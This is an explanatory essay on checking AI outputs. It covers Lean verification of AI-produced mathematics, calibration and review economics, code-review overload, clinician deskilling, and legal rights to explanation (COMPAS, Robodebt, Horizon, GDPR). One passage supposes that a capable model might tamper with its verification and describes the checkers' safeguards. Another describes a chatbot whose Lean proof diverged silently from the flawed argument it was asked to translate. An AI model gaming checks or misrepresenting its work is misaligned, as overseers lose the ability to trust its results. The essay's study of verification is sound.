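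A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. If someone defines "even" wrongly, Lean will still check a theorem about the wrong numbers. A correct-looking formula can also mislead, because Lean's usual conventions make 2 − 3 equal 0 for counting numbers and make any number divided by zero equal 0. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls the result of such a slip a theorem that is "true and off target". Somebody who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

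### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by a model it had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For the others, readers had only the written argument, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of them "could have issues".

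OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said its own audit had found the problems and it had released about half of the results without full verification. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he expected people to find more errors.

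The manuscripts also depend on one another. One is a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its 62 pages rely on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed. A mathematician who checked every line of that manuscript would still not know whether the theorem was true.

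The best example of a checkable output is a 199-page manuscript about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It claims that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is only nine lines long, that it uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, the shared mathematics library for the proof checker Lean, and that an outsider has repeated the check. A specialist can read the statement in a few minutes but would need weeks or months to read the manuscript.

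Results without a Lean proof still need a patient human reader, but some of the manuscripts are too unclear to check. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* describes a senior mathematician who tried to read one about a problem he had long found interesting. He said that if a journal had sent it to him, he would have rejected it at once because it was so unclear. One of his colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol about another result, and the chatbot called it a serious hallucination, but that system is also opaque and might be wrong too.

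### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof supports the theorem, but not necessarily the argument in the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the chatbot returned a valid proof that used the right factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the new proof might have concluded that the original was sound.

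They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced in September, a month before the 722 manuscripts. In one place the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, that he thought the Lean code did contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean code, but one who wants to use a bound from the paper has to check it separately.

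Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because ordinary mathematical writing is too ambiguous. Even if they are right, a specialist can still read one short Lean statement and decide whether it expresses the intended claim.

People can also disagree about which statement is the right one to prove. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) objects that OpenAI's result concerns a fluid pushed by a specially designed external force, not one left to itself. The official description of the prize problem allows such a force, so a formal statement could match that description exactly and still not answer the question that interests him. There is less doubt about the proof's logic. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that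 members of the Lean community had tested the proof with checkers they wrote themselves, and that it passed.

Simon's method is still in use, though. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous prize problem, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until they release it, everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's claim.

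### A proof too long for anyone to read

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis says that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, on four grounds.

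| What might have been wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement might not be the Riemann Hypothesis. | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib. |
| The files might be incomplete or contain errors. | Dozens of people compiled them and got the same result. |
| The files might prove a different theorem. | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement. |
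| One of the inferences might be invalid. | Several checkers, by different authors and in different languages, examined the proof. |

The proof took far longer to find than to check. Alpöge had begun working on the problem in earnest on 6 October. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, when the mathematician Andrew Sutherland tested the finished proof, one checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with some of them months earlier.

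People may reasonably suspect that a capable model might tamper with the test, and the checkers addressed this too. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. Recognising that it was being tested would not have helped the model either, because the proof was already finished.

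This case is in one way stranger than Simon's, because Simon claimed to have followed his own proofs, while Alpöge admitted that he had published the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". But the Martians had no way to test what Simon said, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can run the checkers on Alpöge's files. The proof also settles the weaker claim in OpenAI's zeta manuscript, because if every zero has a real part of 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8, but it doesn't show that the manuscript's 199-page argument for that claim is sound.

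### Answers that come without proofs

Most answers people want from AI systems can't be proved correct, but a lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, and a programmer can test its code, though tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. The model's own explanation of its reasoning is a weaker check because it may have been produced after the answer. A full check often takes more effort than the answer is worth, so it helps to know which answers are most likely to be wrong.

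A system can help with this if its confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The bank defended its 8% estimate for the bakery owner on these grounds.

To test a model's calibration, a firm could collect 500 answers in which the model stated 80% confidence and have experts mark them. If the model is well calibrated, about 400 should be right, though chance could easily move the total by about 15 either way. The firm should repeat the test after every update and for every new kind of work. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions was well calibrated after its initial training, but much less so after the further training that prepared it for use as a chatbot.

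A useful model has to be calibrated, and it also has to give high confidence to some answers and low confidence to others. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a model's answers are wrong 2% of the time, an undetected error costs $10,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Without a review, the expected loss on each answer is 0.02 × $10,000 = $200. With a review, the reviewer still misses a fifth of the errors, so the expected loss is $40 plus the cost of the review. The review is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than $160. In general, a check is worthwhile when

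error rate × chance of detection × cost of the error > cost of checking.

Calibrated confidence supplies the error rate for each answer. With the same reviewer and the same cost of error, the most that a check is worth varies widely:

| Model's confidence | Error rate | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5% | $40 |
| 98% | 2% | $160 |
| 90% | 10% | $800 |
| 80% | 20% | $1,600 |

If each review costs $100, the firm should review every answer below 98.75% confidence and can accept the rest without review, except for a few it checks at random. Without those random checks, it could not tell if the model had become overconfident, and the figures in the rule would slowly go out of date.

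The rule leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of correct answers and each objection costs $100 to sort out, reviewing an answer at 98% confidence is worth about $155 instead of $160. The difference hardly matters here, but it would if reviewers objected often or if a false alarm led to surgery.

A bigger problem is that people get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Suppose an error costs a firm $10,000. If a better model halves the error rate to 1% and the reviewer's chance of catching an error drops from 80% to 60%, a check is worth $60. The firm may be right to check less, but it would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still catch the same share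 of errors.

The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If a bank wrongly refuses the bakery owner a loan, it may lose a few hundred dollars in interest while she loses her business. A bank that counts only its own loss will check far fewer refusals than she would want.

### Prison sentences and long-range forecasts

Some decisions cannot be checked quickly, however much effort is spent. If a judge asks a system how long to imprison a burglar, the answer may depend partly on a prediction that the burglar would reoffend. If he then spends four years in prison, nobody will see whether he would have reoffended had he been free. The answer also depends on how much punishment burglary deserves, and no later event will show whether the system got that right.

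If reviewers have almost no chance of recognising a bad sentence, the formula gives a review almost no value, however much is at stake. That result is a reason to be wary of using the system at all rather than a reason to accept its sentences unchecked.

A city deciding how high to build a sea wall for 2080 has to build it long before anyone can test the model's forecast. Its engineers can check the data and the arithmetic, and they can compare the model's earlier short-term forecasts with what happened, but those forecasts answered easier questions. If the model gave a 70% chance that the sea would stay below a certain level, even the sea level in 2080 wouldn't show whether 70% was right.

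### More code than people can review

Even when people can check an output, they may not have time. Software companies usually require a colleague to review each proposed code change, known as a pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

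The company had roughly reached that goal by April 2026. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

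Code quality didn't visibly decline. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had taken more effort than they were worth, which would be consistent with the rule for checking. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, and that code can be hard to maintain even if nobody reverses it. They also studied only one company, with unusually generous budgets for AI tools, so the results may not be typical.

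AI reviewers don't clearly solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty, and its interviews suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review. Of the developers surveyed, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid, which adds to their work. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, whereas Lean's various checkers were written separately to avoid that problem.

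### Whether checkers keep their skill

A person who relies on a system for long enough may lose the ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but they used it for only some patients. The researchers could therefore compare how well doctors did without the system before and after its introduction.

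In the three months before the AI system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Chance would not easily explain the difference of six percentage points, which remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggested that the doctors had become less attentive when working without the system.

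The study can't establish that, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with the AI system switched on, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was still below the rate before it arrived. Loss of skill might explain that too, but so might a heavier workload or a change in the patients.

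Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so if AI did cause the drop, it may have been a temporary lapse of attention. Researchers could check this with a longer trial that randomly assigns some doctors to work without the system for a year, then tests every doctor without it. Meanwhile, a hospital could schedule regular sessions with the system switched off and see whether its doctors' detection rates fall.

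## The case that people are owed reasons, however accurate the system

Suppose the bank tests its network on its own borrowers, repeats the test after every update, and has staff check the doubtful cases. The bakery owner might accept that the network predicts defaults better than any loan officer and still object that nobody will tell her why the bank turned her down. Some philosophers and lawyers think she is right to object. An accurate system's decisions are likely to be correct, but these critics think a decision that exercises power over someone should also be *legitimate*, which means that the people who made it had the right to do so and did so in an acceptable way. Citizens of a state that convicted only guilty people but held every trial in secret would still have reason to complain.

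Much of this debate concerns prison sentences, because few institutions have more power over a person than a criminal court.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program that Northpointe sells to courts and prisons. COMPAS compares a defendant's record and interview answers with data on other offenders, then rates his risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, scores of 8 and above count as high. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales, which cover the period before trial, reoffending in general, and violence.

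The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of people instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

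In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It accepted that Loomis couldn't see how COMPAS calculated his score, but pointed out that he could see the score and check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12). He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. How the program used a defendant's sex was secret too, so the two sides couldn't agree on it, but the court held that using sex made the scores more accurate.

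Being able to check the answers helps less than the court suggests. The law professor Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that a parole board had refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, despite his almost spotless record in prison. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but because the weights were secret, he couldn't show the board how much the mistake had raised his score.

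### What the court allowed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and what conditions to attach to probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. A judge who considers a score also has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that includes a score must warn the judge of five things:

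- Northpointe has kept secret how the program weighs its factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it to help prison and probation staff plan treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

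These rules are hard to follow. Diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether to imprison him, so the first permitted use is difficult to separate from the first forbidden one. A judge who reads that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 6 or a 10. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rules by adding that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court took this as a sign that the score had done no harm. But there is little point in showing judges a score that never changes a sentence, and a defendant whose sentence does change because of it has a reason to want to know how it works.

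Another justice, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the result but said the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief about it. *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court in October 2016. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following June.

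### ProPublica and Northpointe

Two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts its finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk (44.9% compared with 23.5%). Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low-risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

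In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and by that standard COMPAS did fairly well. Among defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A group of criminal-justice researchers concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show bias.

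Both sides' figures were correct. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses. In this invented example, the score labels 60% of the reoffenders in each group high-risk, and 60% of the people labeled high-risk in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
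| Others with a high-risk label | 200 | 120 |
| Chance that a high-risk label is right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a person who won't reoffend gets one | 200 in 500 (40%) | 120 in 700 (17%) |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get the label as one in group B. In general, if *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of those whom the score catches, and *v* the chance that a high-risk label is right,

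chance of wrongly labelling a harmless person = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *c* and *v* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the chance of a wrong label must differ too. A more accurate score would narrow the gap, but someone would still have to decide which kind of fairness matters more. ProPublica said in its answer to Northpointe that the scores might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Northpointe's engineers had in effect chosen between these kinds of fairness for courts in several states, and defendants couldn't ask them to defend the choice.

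All these figures also count people as reoffenders only if the police caught them. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups, and the error carries over into both analyses.

### Untrained people and two variables

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid questioned whether COMPAS was accurate enough to justify its use. They recruited 400 people online, who had little or no experience of criminal justice, and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants from the Broward County data. When the participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, they were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then built a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it was right about 67% of the time.

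*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a repeat of the experiment with nearly identical results. But formulas predicted more accurately than people on three other sets of data, and also when participants weren't told after each guess whether they had been right. That condition is closer to a judge's situation, since judges rarely find out. So the experiment is weak evidence that untrained people predict as well as formulas, but the finding about the two-variable formula is harder to dismiss.

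In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Northpointe complained that Dressel and Farid had said COMPAS used 137 inputs, when most of those items measured a defendant's needs and had no effect on the risk score. The company may well be right, but researchers shouldn't have to guess how many inputs go into a score that can influence whether someone goes to prison.

Cynthia Rudin, whose work on interpretable models came up earlier in connection with medicine, used the same Florida records in a 2019 paper. She and her colleagues had developed a method that searches for short lists of rules, and it produced this one:

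1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and they are easy to challenge. Anyone can see that the first rule predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. The lawyers in *Loomis* couldn't establish how COMPAS treated men and women.

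Rudin thinks explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute for a model people can understand. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, the court could use the explanation as the model instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group his case is in. Her argument is persuasive for criminal records, where simple models do as well as complicated ones. But COMPAS doesn't test the claim that people are owed reasons *however* accurate a system is, because someone can object to COMPAS on grounds of accuracy alone.

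### Rule by algorithm

To defend the stronger claim, we have to imagine a system that is far better than any judge and that nobody can explain. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher calls government through such systems "algocracy". In an algocracy, officials remain in their posts, but algorithms gather and organise the information they act on, and so limit what people can do or understand.

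His example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to keep books with books and kettles with kettles. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, records the place, and plots a route for the worker who has to fetch it. This is more efficient, and the workers understand the general purpose, but they couldn't find a kettle without the software. Danaher fears that courts and government departments could end up in the same position, and argues roughly as follows:

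1. A legitimate public decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

One could reply that taxpayers need only know that a program picks out likely tax evaders, not which details of their accounts it responds to. Danaher thinks that is too little if the state is to respect people as equals, because they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the program uses. But few citizens could explain how their tax authority chose whom to audit before it had computers, and most could not follow their country's tax code. So either governments have lacked legitimacy for a very long time, or the first premise needs a more exact account of who has to understand what.

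Danaher doesn't conclude that people should abandon these systems. A program might catch more tax evaders than an understaffed office could, and with careful design it might be less biased than a police officer choosing whom to search. He thinks we may have to give up some understanding to get these benefits, and he doubts that any single remedy, including human review, would remove the conflict.

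### Explanations for the person judged

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives a more exact account of what people need to understand. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns the charge against him, so he can't defend himself. He also doesn't know the rules, so he couldn't have avoided the charge by behaving differently. He lacks what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes corrected.

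People can't easily walk away from courts, employers or lenders, as they often can from a private club with baffling rules. Vredenburgh thinks that institutions like these must allow informed self-advocacy to be fair and legitimate. Accuracy isn't part of her argument, so even a perfectly accurate credit score wouldn't answer it. The bakery owner would still need to know what lenders reward to plan for next year's application.

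One of Vredenburgh's examples shows why people may need reasons as well as evidence of a mistake. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the worst result, on a personality test that the employers used. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, realised that the test might be illegal discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and if they knew only their score, they would have no idea whether anything was wrong with it.

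A right to explanation would be useless if institutions couldn't afford to honour it or people couldn't understand the explanations. Vredenburgh therefore asks for fairly general explanations, which state the rules behind a decision and why those rules are appropriate, and for free expert help in using them. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, which suggests that the cost is bearable. But Vredenburgh also proposes that the owner of a complex algorithm could explain it through a simpler one that usually gives the same answers. Rudin warns about this kind of explanation. If the two algorithms disagree about the bakery owner, she may spend a year paying off a credit card that had nothing to do with her rejection.

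### Explanations for the public

Kyle Behm wanted an explanation for himself, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. In a democracy, people authorise others to govern them and set limits on that power. They can't enforce those limits or withdraw their permission unless they can find out what is being done in their name.

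Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 litter wardens at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up a wrapper you didn't drop. He may be a real warden, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the stranger's order gives you no reason to obey, because people can't have authority over others who have no way of recognising it.

London argues that patients should prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that if good results were enough, people would have no reason to object to a wise and kind dictator. He also thinks medicine is a special case, because doctors can run randomised trials and usually want the same thing as their patients. A court that jails a defendant can't test its prediction that way, and the defendant's interests are not the same as the prosecutor's.

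The comparison with a dictator works well for courts and benefit offices. It is less convincing for an ordinary bank, which doesn't govern its customers and has competitors. But it becomes stronger if every bank in the country buys the same scoring system.

Lazar demands less than his opening argument suggests. He wants a reasonably competent citizen to be able to find out which rules an institution applied, what data it used, who authorised the system, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the decision. If secrecy is necessary, as with some military systems, elected representatives could receive the explanation in private. He doesn't ask anyone to explain a neural network's weights, and most of what he does ask for is possible with an opaque network. But he also wants to know whether a system decided for the right reasons, which would require somebody to understand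 what the network responds to.

### Raz's test

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the best reply to these arguments. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he proposed that someone normally has legitimate authority over us if we would better follow the reasons that already apply to us by following that person's directions than by trying to work out what to do ourselves. Raz also introduced the idea of a pre-emptive reason, which some philosophers now apply to AI.

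An insulin pump that sets its own doses can pass this test. A diabetic has a strong reason to keep her blood sugar steady. If she does this better by following the pump than by judging the doses herself, the pump has the kind of authority that matters, whether or not she understands its program. Insisting on an explanation first would put her pride ahead of her health. Raz also noticed that people can catch some mistakes without redoing an authority's reasoning. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong.

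Raz's test works less well for Loomis, because COMPAS advised the judge rather than telling Loomis what to do. The test could show that the judge would sentence better by following COMPAS, but sentencing has purposes that a prediction of reoffending doesn't address. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that judges also have to consider punishment and deterrence. The bank's network likewise advises the bank rather than the bakery owner, whose reasons for wanting a loan aren't considered.

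Raz himself set limits on the test. He thought that on some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. In 2006 he added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. This requirement brings him closer to Lazar than the insulin pump example suggests, although a published track record might be enough to satisfy it.

### Appeal without explanation

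Another reply is that people want a wrong decision reversed more than they want to understand it. Suppose one bank sends the bakery owner an honest two-page explanation of its model but won't reconsider its decision. A second bank explains nothing about its model but lets her bring her accounts to someone who can overrule it that week. She would probably prefer the second bank. In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that a right to explanation could burden people instead of giving them a remedy, since most have neither the time nor the expertise to use the explanations.

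But people need some information to appeal. If the second bank won't tell her that her rent was the problem, she may bring the wrong papers. A right of appeal also helps her much more if the bank must show that its decision was sound than if she must show that it wasn't. A scandal in Australia suggests that neither explanations nor individual appeals are enough.

### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. If a person didn't supply better records, the program divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

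Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other 13 fortnights while claiming benefits. The program would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then treat her reports of no income as false and calculate a debt. People who received these debt letters had to prove them wrong, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

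The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law.

Robodebt involved no machine learning. Its rule was simple division, which officials could have explained in a sentence. Vredenburgh and Lazar both use the case to argue that revealing a system's general rule can be enough to expose its faults, and they are right that the fault was easy to see once people knew the rule. But journalists and welfare advocates had identified the fault by early 2017, and the government continued to use averaging until November 2019. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. One tribunal member, Terry Carney, held several times that these debts had no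 legal basis, but the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and the department neither challenged them in a higher court nor changed its practice. When Madeleine Masterton sued, the department dropped her debt, which left the court nothing to decide. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato took her case far enough for the government to admit in court that her debt was unlawful.

So people needed a public ruling that the department had to apply to everyone, not just an explanation or a chance to appeal individually.

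### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the Post Office in Britain began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster responsible, and many paid the difference from their own savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. Helpline staff often told sub-postmasters who called that nobody else was having trouble.

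Horizon had bugs. In Dalmellington in Scotland, for example, it recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A High Court judge found in 2019 that such errors could have caused shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat. Parliament quashed most of the English convictions in 2024.

Horizon wasn't machine learning either. Engineers could trace its faults, and Fujitsu's engineers had known about some of them for years. An expert with the system's records could have explained many of the shortfalls. Robodebt and Horizon are therefore poor evidence about the special difficulties of neural networks, but they do show that institutions can treat a computer's output as correct even when its workings are simple enough to check. An opaque network would make errors harder for a future sub-postmaster to challenge,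 since she would need more than the records to show what had gone wrong.

The law made it easier for the Post Office to win. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission thought this too burdensome, and Parliament repealed the requirement. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine is working unless there is evidence that it isn't. Sub-postmasters who challenged Horizon therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases.

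The presumption is an especially bad fit for machine learning. A neural network that is right 90% of the time is working as its makers intended even when it gets the other 10% wrong. Proof that it had no bugs would be very little help to a court deciding whether to trust its output in a particular case.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes on its own. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A bank could try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice made that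 harder in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Another article of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. The Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of how her data was used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If a company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the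 material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

That last rule would have helped Loomis, because Northpointe would have had to let somebody examine its method. The ruling also requires less of neural networks than it may seem to. The bank can change the bakery owner's rent figure, run the network again and tell her that the estimate fell from 8% to 5%, although nobody knows why. That would help her plan, but it wouldn't show that rent should count for so much.

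Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies have more freedom to make fully automated decisions unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They still have to tell people about significant decisions, let them contest the result, and let them ask for human intervention.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's credit or decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the institution to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override them.

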